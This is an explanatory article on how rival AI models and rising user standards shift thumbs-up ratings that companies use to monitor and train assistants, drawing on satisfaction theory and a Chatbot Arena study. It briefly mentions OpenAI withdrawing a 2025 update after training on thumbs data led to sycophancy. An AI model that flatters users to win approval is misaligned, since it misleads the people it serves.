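# How rival AI models and earlier versions affect users' thumbs-up ratings, and what this does to training

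## What a thumbs-up records and what companies use it for

Thumbs data are users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on answers in AI products such as ChatGPT or Claude. AI companies use these clicks to monitor their models, choose between versions and train new ones. A click reflects both the answer and what the user expects from AI, and those expectations change when a competitor releases a stronger model or the company replaces its own.

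Suppose an analyst asks the same assistant every Monday to summarise a supplier contract. The summaries are accurate, and she usually gives them a thumbs-up. She then spends a week with a rival's new model, which summarises contracts equally well and also lists the clauses that conflict with each other. When she returns to her usual assistant, its summary is as good as before, but she has to find the conflicts herself, so she gives it a thumbs-down. The assistant hasn't changed, but her standard, the quality an answer must reach before she counts it as good, has risen. The rival model is her outside option (something she could use instead), and her recent week with it is her exposure. An earlier version of the same product can also be an outside option, for instance when users preferred it to its replacement. The company's log records her earlier thumbs-up and her later thumbs-down, but not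 the week she spent with the rival.

### Two decisions in one click

Users decide whether to rate an answer and, if so, which button to press. Most answers get no rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 fairly regular users produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200, or 0.6%. These ratings appeared in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to motivation, since developers have little reason to interrupt their work to rate an answer.

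Other products show similar rates. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports 690 votes on 27,587 comments, or 2.5%, for a public web tool that comments on research papers. At Meta, users can hold a finger on a chatbot message to attach a heart, which is similar to a thumbs-up, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages receive one. Rates are far higher where rating is part of the task. In a trial of an AI agent for clinical genetics, the researchers asked participants to submit feedback on each completed analysis, and *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 submissions for 111 conversations.

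Less is known about why people rate. The most direct evidence comes from *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), which surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, and just over half of that group said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are much higher than the Google study's 0.6%, but the survey relied on memory, counted occasions of use rather than turns, and sought out people who had given feedback, so it does not represent ChatGPT users in general. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the buttons, though the association was weak.

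Cooper and Zafiroglu asked about motives only among the 152 respondents who had also left written comments. The most common motive was to contribute to AI development, well ahead of commenting on a particular use, reporting a fault or suggesting a feature. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the named motives. People who write comments are probably more public-spirited than those who only click, so these answers may not explain ratings left without a comment. Among 78 respondents who had given no feedback, 35% did not know they could, 27% lacked the time or interest, and 22% were satisfied and saw no need.

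That last group shows that silence can be a form of approval. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often just end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two large collections of chat logs and found that later messages often contain complaints and seldom praise. Button ratings, however, were mostly positive in two datasets. The paper-reviewing tool received 1.44 upvotes for each downvote. In a sample of more than 560,000 rated Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.8% had a thumbs-up.

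These shares depend on how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click, as well as on how many are satisfied, so none of them is a satisfaction rate. Suppose 80% of a product's answers satisfy the user, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 3% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Ten thousand answers then yield 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so 57% of the ratings are positive. If dissatisfied users grow tired of complaining and only 2% of them click, the share rises to 67%, even though users are as satisfied as before.

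### Monitoring, choosing and training

The clicks are sparse, but they carry some information about how users feel. Han and colleagues compared Meta AI users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in their second week. After adjusting for how heavily people used the product on the first day, a thumbs-up ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and a thumbs-down ratio ten points higher with 7% lower odds. This is a correlation, but it helps explain why companies keep the buttons.

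The simplest use is watching for regressions, meaning changes that make a product worse. A company records the usual share of thumbs-up and investigates when it drops. The software company GitLab planned its buttons for this purpose. Its *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback* gives the goal of the first phase as a baseline for tracking sentiment without disrupting users' work. Companies have also used the raw share to show how good a product is. Soon after launching its AI-powered Bing search, Microsoft announced that 71% of ratings were thumbs-up, according to the trade site Search Engine Roundtable. It is hard to say whether 71% was good without a comparison.

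To choose between versions of a product, companies usually compare them in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions during the same period. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before it releases a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs data, users' choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use.

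Training is the most consequential use. A company first trains a reward model on human judgments to score answers. When the judgments are clicks, each training example is a conversation with an answer and a yes or a no, and the reward model learns to estimate the probability of a yes for answers that no user has rated. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to change the assistant. The assistant writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many prompts. A small number of clicks can therefore shape the answers given to millions of people who never rate one.

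Companies normally combine several such scores, including ones for correctness and safety. Meta has trained a version of its assistant partly on predictions of users' heart reactions, and OpenAI added a reward signal from thumbs data to an April 2025 update that it withdrew within days. OpenAI's account of that episode still says the signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong," but the analyst gave hers because she had seen something better.

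### A model of the rating

A short formula makes the problem precise. Let q be the quality that a user perceives in an answer and s the user's standard, both on the same scale. Among rated answers, the chance of a thumbs-up is

P(thumbs-up) = σ(q − s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An answer that meets the standard has q − s = 0 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. An answer one unit above the standard has a 73% chance, and an answer one unit below has a 27% chance.

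The curve follows from a simple account of how people judge. A user presses thumbs-up when the answer seems good enough, but that impression varies with mood, attention and the details of the question. If ε is this variation, the user approves when q + ε is greater than s. When ε follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution centred on zero, the probability of approval is σ(q − s). The formula covers only which button the user presses, the second of the two decisions. The first, whether to rate at all, determines whose q and s the logged ratings reflect.

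Quality here means quality as the user sees it. A correct answer may annoy a developer who does not understand it, as Nam and colleagues point out, and a plausible one with a subtle error may please him. Quality also depends on what the particular user wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort complaints and corrections that users had typed into chats. The model classified 47.9% of them as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. Nobody can sort a thumbs-down this way if it comes without text.

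Now suppose a company's model has q = 1.0 and its users have s = 0. The model gets σ(1.0), or 73% thumbs-up. The company then builds a better successor with q = 1.5, but before it ships, the company's users try a rival's strong new model and their standard rises to s = 1.0. The successor gets σ(0.5), or 62% thumbs-up, eleven points less than the model it improves on.

| | Standard before the rival's release (s = 0) | Standard after it (s = 1.0) |
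|---|---|---|
| Old model (q = 1.0) | 73% | 50% |
| Successor (q = 1.5) | 82% | 62% |

The company sees only the top-left and bottom-right cells in the chart. The successor scores higher within each column, by nine points in one and twelve in the other. To keep the old 73% against the higher standard, the successor would have needed q = 2.0, twice the improvement the company made.

Not every user will have tried the rival. If half the raters have s = 1.0 and the other half still have s = 0, the successor's share is the average of 62% and 82%, which is 72%. The company would see almost no change from 73% and might conclude that a real improvement had achieved nothing. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how many raters have tried the rival as well as on how good the rival is. In the ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, users also could not change a rating after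 submitting it, so a log that spans a rival's release mixes ratings given under different standards.

### What can move the average

Four things can move a product's thumbs-up share from one month to the next:

- the model, which changes q;
- the standard, which changes s;
- who rates;
- what they ask.

A change in who rates or what they ask can move the average rating even when each group's ratings stay the same. This is called a composition effect. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, in a passage quoted by National Review, found that "Asking" messages, in which people seek information or advice, got higher ratings than others, including in direct user feedback. It also found that Asking was growing faster than "Doing", in which people want the model to carry out a task. If, for example, Asking got 85% thumbs-up and Doing got 70%, an increase in Asking from half of all rated messages to 70% would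 raise the overall share from 77.5% to 80.5%, with the same model and the same standards.

In real logs, several things that affect the thumbs-up share can change at once. In the Claude data, the monthly share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The new models Anthropic released during those months are an obvious explanation, but software development, the largest category of rated conversations, was also shrinking as a share of the total. Sharma and colleagues studied a different trend in the same data, a rise in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions, and could not attribute it to the models, the topics or the users. They raise the possibility that as models improve, fewer people click because of plain failures, which would change the mix of rated conversations.

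Even if the raters and their questions stayed fixed, the model and the standard would remain entangled. Turning the formula round gives

q − s = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the thumbs-up share. A share of 73% means that q − s is 1.0, and a share of 62% means that it is 0.5. The log yields the difference and nothing more. The fall from 1.0 to 0.5 fits a better model that faces a higher standard (q = 1.5, s = 1.0), and it fits a worse model that faces the old one (q = 0.5, s = 0) equally well. Adding the same amount to q and to s leaves every predicted click unchanged, so collecting more clicks only measures the difference more precisely.

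A company that serves one version at a time therefore cannot separate q from s using its own log and needs a second point of reference. If it had kept the old model running for some users after the rival's release, that model's thumbs-up rate would have been 50%. The gap between that and the new model's 62% would have shown the half-unit improvement, which was not visible in the chart.

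## How a better alternative changes satisfaction: findings from marketing and psychology

The formula σ(q − s) gives the chance of a thumbs-up from a user with standard s. Marketing researchers and psychologists have proposed several explanations of where that standard comes from and why a rival's release would raise it, but they disagree about whether users think less of an unchanged product when a competitor improves.

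### Where the standard comes from

The best-known model of satisfaction in marketing is Richard Oliver's expectation-disconfirmation model, from *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). A customer forms an expectation of a product, uses it, and compares its performance with that expectation. The difference is called disconfirmation, and it is positive when the product does better than expected. Satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the disconfirmation, so a high expectation raises satisfaction by making the experience seem better, but lowers it by being harder to meet. Satisfaction then influences the customer's attitude and intention to buy. Oliver found support for the model in a two-stage field study of flu inoculation, which included people who had the injection and people who did not. *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a summary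 from Newcastle University, lists a further step of cognitive adjustment, after which the customer meets the product again with a revised expectation.

In Oliver's model, the expectation is about the product itself. The analyst who spent a week with a rival assistant expected accurate summaries from her usual one, and she still got them when she came back. Oliver's model therefore predicts that her satisfaction won't fall, unless the rival's release makes her expect more of her usual assistant too, perhaps because she assumes its maker has caught up.

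Cadotte, Woodruff and Jenkins (1983), in *Modeling Consumer Satisfaction Processes Using Experience-Based Norms*, replaced the customer's expectation of a product with a norm formed from experience, including experience with other brands. A user can correctly predict what her assistant will do and still think that an assistant should do more. Users therefore become less satisfied with an unchanged product after they try a better competitor, and how much less depends on which norm they hold. Suppose she has used five assistants of quality 1.0 and then tries one of quality 3.0. Her norm rises from 1.0 to 1.33 if it is the average of the assistants she knows, or to 3.0 if it is the best of them.

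The 1983 paper also proposed a zone of indifference around the norm, in which performance leaves the customer neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. This may be one reason most AI answers get no click. It also suggests that when the norm rises, thumbs-up could drop first, because answers that used to please people would now fall within the zone, and thumbs-down could increase only later.

*Expectations and Norms in Models of Consumer Satisfaction* (Cadotte, Woodruff and Jenkins, 1987) compared models built on three standards, measuring people before and after consumption in three situations. The results supported the general idea that satisfaction comes from comparing a product with a standard. *Effects of Situation Involvement on Consumers' Use of Standards in Satisfaction/Dissatisfaction Processes* found that the products and brands people use as references depend on how involved they are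 in the occasion. The analyst might therefore expect the rival's quality for an important contract but have no particular standard for a routine email.

A laboratory experiment in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* found that perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expected performance and disconfirmation. This complicates all of the accounts above. If it holds for AI, users could become somewhat more satisfied even when their norms rise by as much as the product improves. In the formula, s would then rise by less than the norm.

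Psychologists had reached a similar idea by studying perception. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964) holds that people judge any stimulus against a reference that pools the stimuli they have experienced. A two-kilogram weight feels heavier after a series of light weights than after a series of heavy ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, apply the theory to AI and stress that the reference covers the whole category. Once the analyst has used the rival, its answers become part of her reference, and the same summary seems worse. Only reading about the release doesn't change her reference.

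In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965), a rating is a weighted average of how far an item lies between the worst and the best the person has seen (its range value) and the proportion of the other items it beats (its frequency value). Suppose the analyst remembers five summaries, with qualities of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The summary of quality 6 lies two-thirds of the way from worst to best and beats three of the other four. With equal weights, its rating is (0.67 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.71. She then sees a summary of quality 10 from the rival. The 6 now lies halfway along the range and beats three of the other five, so its rating falls to 0.55. Two more summaries of quality 10 lower it to 0.46. A single outstanding answer from a rival can therefore lower the rating more than the next two together, because only the first one stretches the range.

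The theory that deals most directly with outside options comes from John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, who wrote about personal relationships in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). They distinguished two standards. The comparison level is what a person feels entitled to, given the outcomes they have had or have seen others get, and it determines satisfaction. The comparison level for alternatives is the best outcome the person believes they could get elsewhere, and it determines whether they stay. Someone can therefore leave a relationship they are content in for a better one, or stay in a miserable one because they see no better option. When a rival AI product improves, the comparison level for alternatives immediately rises for every user who hears of it. Some of them may leave while still giving thumbs-up. Their satisfaction falls only if they also come to feel entitled to answers like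 the rival's.

In all of these theories except Oliver's, therefore, trying a rival matters more than knowing about it. In Oliver's, neither matters unless it changes what users expect of the product itself. The theories also give equal weight to a point gained and a point lost, but according to Chen and colleagues' summary, Anderson and Sullivan (1993) found that quality below expectations affected satisfaction more than quality above them. If a shortfall counts double, a half-unit rise in users' standard lowers satisfaction by half a unit for a product one unit above the standard, but by a full unit for a product that only just meets it. A rival's release would then hurt a mediocre product more than a good one, even if both products' users raised their standards by the same amount.

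### Fast and slow adjustment

The idea of a pooled reference becomes precise if the standard is a running average:

s(t+1) = (1 − a)·s(t) + a·(quality just experienced).

Here t is the number of answers a user has seen, from any product, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest answer. An answer seen k steps ago has the weight a(1 − a)^(k−1), so its weight shrinks by the same proportion with each new answer. Half of any change in the standard wears off after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − a) further answers, which is one answer when a = 0.5 and 69 answers when a = 0.01.

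In this example, a user's assistant always gives answers of quality 1.0, and the user's standard has settled at 1.0, so the chance of a thumbs-up is 50%. The user then tries a rival whose answers have quality 3.0 and returns to the old assistant. The table shows the chance that the old assistant's next answer gets a thumbs-up.

| What the user has just seen | a = 0.5 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old assistant | 50% | 50% |
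| One answer from the rival | 27% | 49.5% |
| 100 answers from the rival | 12% | 22% |
| 100 from the rival, then 5 from the old assistant | 48% | 23% |
| 100 from the rival, then 70 from the old assistant | 50% | 35% |

When a is large, the result is a contrast effect: one good answer from the rival nearly halves the chance of a thumbs-up, but the user is almost back to normal after five ordinary answers. A small a produces standard drift, in which a single answer from the rival makes no visible difference but weeks of using it lower ratings for weeks afterwards. An experiment that shows people one strong answer and then a weak one would detect the contrast effect but miss standard drift.

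The running average also explains why ratings can stay flat during rapid progress. Suppose each answer a user sees is better than the last by a small amount g. The user's standard rises too, but it lags behind the quality by a gap that settles at g / a. With a = 0.01 and g = 0.005 the gap is 0.5, so the thumbs-up share stays at 62% even as the answers keep improving. If progress stops, the standard catches up and the share falls to 50%, although no answer has become worse. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, a name that goes back to Brickman and Campbell (1971).

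Taken literally, the formula implies that anyone who uses one unchanging product for long enough will approve of half its answers. People probably tolerate answers somewhat below their average experience. To allow for this, we could subtract a fixed amount from *s*, which would raise all these percentages without changing the order of events. Finding out how large *a* is outside an invented example is harder.

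### Contrast between one judgment and the next

Interviews closely resemble thumbs ratings because the interviewer gives a yes or a no to one candidate after another. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) studied 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 at a consulting company. Both organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random, and neither gave interviewers a quota. Other evaluators rated the same candidates independently, which provided a measure of each candidate's quality that the interviewer's previous interview could not affect.

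Candidates who came directly after a "yes" were less likely to get one, by about 15% in the grant programme and about 40% at the company. The previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate in the sequence. A rise in the previous candidate's measured quality hurt the next candidate 25% to 45% as much as an equal fall in their own. The influence was weaker after a longer break and stronger when the two candidates had the same gender or field of study. The grant programme tried informing interviewers about the problem, but this had no effect.

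Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found the same pattern in speed dating, where participants briefly meet a series of partners and decide whether they want to see each one again. Participants were less likely to say yes to a partner when recent partners had been more attractive, but earlier partners made no difference. Almost all of the effect came from men's decisions, and it weakened as participants gained experience. It was strongest when the partner being judged was moderately attractive. A logistic model of thumbs-up ratings has the same property because its curve is steepest in the middle. If the user's standard rises by half a unit on the log-odds scale, the chance of a thumbs-up falls by 12 points for an answer that started at 50%, but by only 3 points for one that started at 95%. By that logic, a rival's release should mostly change the ratings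 of borderline answers.

Professional investors are subject to contrast effects too. In *A Tough Act to Follow*, Hartzmark and Shue (2017) examined 75,897 earnings announcements by US companies between 1984 and 2013, measuring the surprise in each against analysts' forecasts. They compared companies with similar surprises that reported the day after good or bad news from large companies. When the previous day's news was in the best tenth rather than the worst, the return around a company's own announcement was about 0.55 percentage points lower. This distortion was substantial, since the average large company's shares beat those of similar companies by only 0.08 points around an announcement.

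Hartzmark and Shue conclude that yesterday's news changed how investors perceived today's results, rather than what they had expected. If the news had contained useful information about the company due to report next, investors would have moved its share price at once and left it there. Instead, the price did not move when the news came out, and the distortion disappeared within about 50 trading days. Oliver's model does not account for this, since investors' judgment changed while their expectations stayed the same.

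In the same study, good news from the day before lowered the reaction to strong and weak results by about the same amount, which is consistent with subtracting s from q in the rating formula. News from two or three days earlier had no significant effect, which suggests a very large a. If no other effect were involved, the analyst's week with the rival would stop affecting her ratings soon after she returned.

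The direction of the effect is less certain than these three studies suggest. PsyPost describes research in which judgments moved towards the previous item, a pattern called assimilation, and presents this as the usual result for sequences. Researchers have found assimilation in scores for Olympic gymnasts, price estimates and marks for student essays, but contrast in scores for synchronised diving. The Conversation reports assimilation in a 2016 experiment that asked people to call each face in a series attractive or unattractive, a choice similar to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a 2021 experiment, participants looked at the previous face without rating it, and the result was contrast. The bias may therefore depend on whether people had to judge the previous item. AI users seldom rate what they see, so most are closer to the participants who only looked, which suggests contrast, but the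 direction of the short-term effect remains uncertain.

### Standards that people bring with them

People adjust more slowly when they move to a new city. Simonsohn and Loewenstein (2006) used a long-running survey of American families to compare people who had moved to the same city from different places. Those from expensive cities rented more expensive homes than similar locals, and those from cheap cities rented cheaper ones. When they moved again within the new city, the difference disappeared.

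Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2019), in *Memory and Reference Prices*, repeated the study with twenty more years of data from the same survey. They controlled for income, education, family size and how much the household had spent on housing relative to its old city. When two otherwise identical households came from cities whose rents differed by one standard deviation, the rents they paid in the new city differed by 3.4%. After a second move within the new city, the old rents had no detectable influence, but that sample was too small to establish that the effect had shrunk. Newcomers can look up local rents in an afternoon, so ignorance of prices is a poor explanation for the first result. Households seem to have kept judging rents by those in their old city until they had enough experience of the new one.

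Bordalo and colleagues explain this with a refinement of the running average. People compare a price with the prices it brings to mind, and similar ones come to mind more easily. The norm is

norm = old rent + w·(new rent − old rent).

The weight w grows with π, the share of local rents among a person's memories, and is larger than π because old, dissimilar rents come to mind less readily. If S is how readily a memory comes to mind, with S = 1 for rents like the current one, then w = π / (π + (1 − π)·S(old)). A person with π = 0.2 who recalls the old rents only a quarter as readily has w = 0.5, so the norm has already moved halfway. The model also implies that someone who once lived in a city like the new one adapts faster, and the data weakly support this.

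For AI, this would mean users have separate standards for different tasks. A week of excellent contract summaries from a rival would raise the analyst's standard for contract summaries but barely affect what she wants from a birthday poem. Contrast effects are stronger between similar interview candidates, which supports this idea, and Radbruch and Schiprowski explain that pattern with the same memory model.

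The rent data contradict the idea that shortfalls always have a larger effect than pleasant surprises. Almost all the carry-over came from people who moved to cheaper cities, where rents were a pleasant surprise. Loss aversion would produce the opposite pattern. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to perception, since a $200 difference is more noticeable when rents are low. Simonsohn and Loewenstein had tested for an asymmetry in their shorter dataset and found none. Whether disappointment has a larger effect than delight may therefore depend on the setting. The rent data also record what people chose to pay, not how satisfied they said they were.

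Web search is closer to AI assistants. *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* (Liu and Han, 2020) analyzed 1,840 search sessions in which people worked on set tasks, divided into 5,225 single-query segments. Satisfaction was associated with gains and losses relative to reference points as well as with the final outcome. Statistical models that included those gains and losses often predicted satisfaction better than models based on outcomes alone. The best and last moments of a session particularly influenced how people judged the whole. A running average accounts for the influence of the last moment but not the best one, because the best moment's weight would fade like any other's. Parducci's range value fits better here, because the best item continues to define the top of the scale. However, the study covers reference points within a search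 session and does not show what happens when people try a competing search engine.

Book prizes look like another case of rising standards. *The Paradox of Publicity* (Kovács and Sharkey, 2014) compared thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 English-language books, half of them winners of a major award between 2007 and 2011 and half finalists. In the two years after the award, the winners' ratings fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as Dawn reported, while the finalists' held steady. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* lists three possible reasons: a prize attracts readers who would not normally choose that kind of book, puts off readers who dislike popular things, and raises expectations.

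The researchers tested the first reason by predicting each reader's rating from that person's past ratings of similar books. Before the award, the predictions for winners and finalists were equal. Afterwards they were lower for the winners, so the new readers would probably have liked the book less even without the prize. According to Chicago Booth Review (2014), the negative effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for changing tastes and growing popularity. Most of the fall therefore came from a change in who read the books, and the study gives little support to the theory that prizes lower ratings by raising readers' standards. The researchers needed the readers' earlier ratings to distinguish between these two explanations.

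### When people don't compare, and when scores rise

A rival can lower a model's ratings only if it affects the user's judgment, and there is good evidence that people often ignore alternatives. In *Comparison neglect in upgrade decisions*, Sela and Leboeuf ran five experiments on real and hypothetical upgrades of products such as phones and apps, and found that people frequently failed to compare the new version with the one they already owned, even though they knew they should. In one of the studies, 78% called the comparison a necessary part of the decision and 95% agreed that comparisons were important, according to the University of Florida. Mentioning the current product was not enough, and people made the comparison only when the researchers explicitly reminded them to think about that product, according to WashU's *The urge to upgrade* (2016).

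In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues found that buyers often failed to consider what else they could do with their money, and that reminders made them buy less or choose cheaper options. Similarly, the mere existence of a better AI model may not affect a user's ratings. A user in the middle of a task has even less reason than a shopper to think about alternatives.

These findings are a serious problem for theories in which users deliberately weigh their outside options, but less of a problem for adaptation, which requires no deliberate comparison. The evidence suggests that the interviewers compared each candidate with the last one without trying to. Sela and Leboeuf's participants were also deciding whether to buy something, whereas someone who rates an answer has just used the product. A rival most likely matters when users are exposed to it or when something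 reminds them of it, as a launch can. *An Unintended Consequence of Product Upgrades* found that people who did not own an earlier version welcomed a brand's upgrade, while owners sometimes reacted badly to it.

Scores can also rise without a matching rise in quality. Chen and colleagues recount that this happened in an online labour market studied by Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), where clients rate the freelancers they hire. Average scores rose sharply over time, so a high score came to mean less. Filippas and his co-authors attribute the rise to clients' reluctance to harm the freelancers they rate. If most freelancers have near-perfect scores, a slightly lower one can lose a freelancer work, so clients round up, which raises the average further.

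Ratings in the freelance labour market show that people's standards can't depend only on a running average of the quality they have experienced, because social pressure can also push scores up. This pressure should be weaker in thumbs data, since a thumbs-down on a chatbot doesn't cause a freelancer to lose work, though users who feel warmly towards an assistant may still avoid giving it one. The evidence so far suggests that people judge AI more harshly over time. Chen and colleagues found that verdicts on unchanged models became harsher over the months on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. They found no sign of a momentary contrast effect.

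## Measured changes in how people rate unchanged AI models

If a model stays the same, any change in its ratings must come from the users, their questions or the way the product delivers the answers. Chen and colleagues used this reasoning to study 1,260,967 votes that Chatbot Arena visitors cast on unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

During those months, the research organisation LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena, a site where anyone could question AI models for free. A visitor wrote a prompt, and two models picked by the site answered side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor could continue the conversation before voting for Model A, Model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site revealed the models' names only after the vote, so voters couldn't simply reward a famous name.

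Picking A or B is a comparative rating, a choice between two answers seen side by side. "Both are bad" is an absolute rating, a verdict on the answers by themselves, and it is the closest thing on the site to a thumbs-down. In the notation of the rating formula, a voter presses it when

max(q_A, q_B) < s,

that is, when even the better of the two answers falls short of the voter's standard.

To keep q fixed, the study used only models that do not change. OpenAI, Anthropic and others offer dated versions, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as a fixed file. Chen and colleagues excluded names that could refer to different models at different times. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairs, and they compared each pair with itself over time:

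P(both are bad) = α(pair) + β · months.

Each pair has its own usual level, α, and β is the monthly change within pairs. If one pair goes from 10% to 12% in a month and another from 30% to 32%, β is two points. It stays at two points even if the site shows mostly the first pair in one month and mostly the second in the next, which would raise the overall share by about twenty points.

### A higher standard with the same ranking

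Within a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 2.1). Fourteen pairs received at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, and the later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average. One of these pairs matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, both among the strongest models of 2023, so the rise wasn't confined to weak models.

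The fourteen pairs probably give the safest estimate of the size of the change. Most pairs stayed on the site only briefly, and half the votes come from pairs with about two months of history or less, so the long-run trend is pieced together from short, overlapping periods. The monthly rise was 1.54 points for pairs with at least three months of votes and 1.10 for the few with at least six months. The paper's annual rate of about 21 points is extrapolated from a steeper average.

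If we treat the two answers in a pair as equally good, the rise in the fourteen pairs corresponds to an increase in s of 0.36 to 0.50 in the rating formula over about five months. The lower figure assumes that a voter's impressions of the two answers vary independently, and the higher one assumes that the answers pass or fail together. An increase of that size would lower a product's thumbs-up share from 73% to between 62% and 65%, which could easily hide a real improvement in a model. This estimate is rough because people who rate answers inside a product may behave differently from Arena voters.

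The change didn't show in the site's overall figures. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved greatly. A typical model from the last month would have scored about 78% against a typical one from the first, counting a tie as half a win. This looks like the hedonic treadmill, with q and s rising together and the share of rejected answers hardly moving.

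Comparative ratings were much steadier, which is an advantage when companies use them for training. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the change over the whole period. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in the same months, replacing votes for a winner rather than ties. If voters had just grown careless, random clicking would have pulled the stronger model's share towards 50%. The share was less stable in 2023, when the site had few votes and few models. It fell by as much as 9.4 points that year and levelled off only from December.

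### Prompts, settings and page design

Votes on an unchanged model can become harsher even if voters' standards stay the same. People may have started asking harder questions, operators may have run the same model with different settings, or a redesign of the page may have drawn attention to the fourth button. Chen and colleagues estimated the trend in 28 ways to test such explanations. All the estimates were positive, between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month, and all but one were statistically significant. The table shows some of them.

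| Votes included or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Easy prompts in English with a single question | 1.30 points |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 points |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 points |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 points |
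| Only changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 points |
| Without the last week, when traffic surged | 1.56 points |

The weakest part of the analysis is its adjustment for changes in the prompts. The public log contains no prompt text, so the adjustment relies on labels for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. These labels, together with the length of the prompt and conversation, explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, so prompts could have become harder in ways that the labels miss. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if unmeasured features shifted over time as much as the measured ones did, all prompt features together would have to explain about twelve times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole trend. Twelve times is a lot, but the labels are crude.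 A more direct check, using prompts that many people had submitted, found a rise of 1.61 points, but with so few votes that the interval includes zero.

Changes in settings are a less likely explanation. An operator can give a fixed model new hidden instructions or a different length limit, but either would usually change how much the model writes. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models, and only 8 passed a strict test for steady answer length. The rise among pairs of those 8 models was smaller than average but still clear. Changes to the voting page are an even less likely cause. LMSYS edited the page's code 56 times during the period, and the jumps in "both are bad" votes around the eleven largest edits averaged 1.6 points, the same as around 36 ordinary dates.

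### Returning voters and newcomers

The trend could also come from a change in who votes. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. Compared with their own earlier votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter test used only cases in which the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later. The rise was 2.30 points a month, but with just 11,642 votes the interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6. The log identifies voters by network address, so one voter may be a household or an office. The most frequent visitors also have disproportionate weight, since the 24,508 are 6% of voters but cast 29% of the votes.

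Some of this rise could come from practice at judging rather than from better AI elsewhere. In the same calendar month, people with at least ten earlier votes chose "both are bad" 2.56 points more often than people with fewer. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduces the rise within individual voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, so practice on the site accounts for only part of it.

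Newcomers had no such practice, but they also became harsher. With each later month of arrival, a newcomer's first recorded vote on the same pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Whatever made them harsher happened before they voted on Arena, as we would expect if they had been using better models elsewhere. Later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people, such as professionals with stricter requirements. First votes alone can't rule that out, but returning voters became harsher too, so a change in who arrived is unlikely to be the full explanation.

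Even within one voter, the cause could be a higher standard or a better ability to notice errors. A person who has learned to spot invented references will see more faults in the same answer, which lowers q as that person perceives it but doesn't change s. The vote is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to a company that trains on the votes, because people who notice more errors provide better information about the answers, while people who have only become harder to please may not.

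### After a battle with a stronger model

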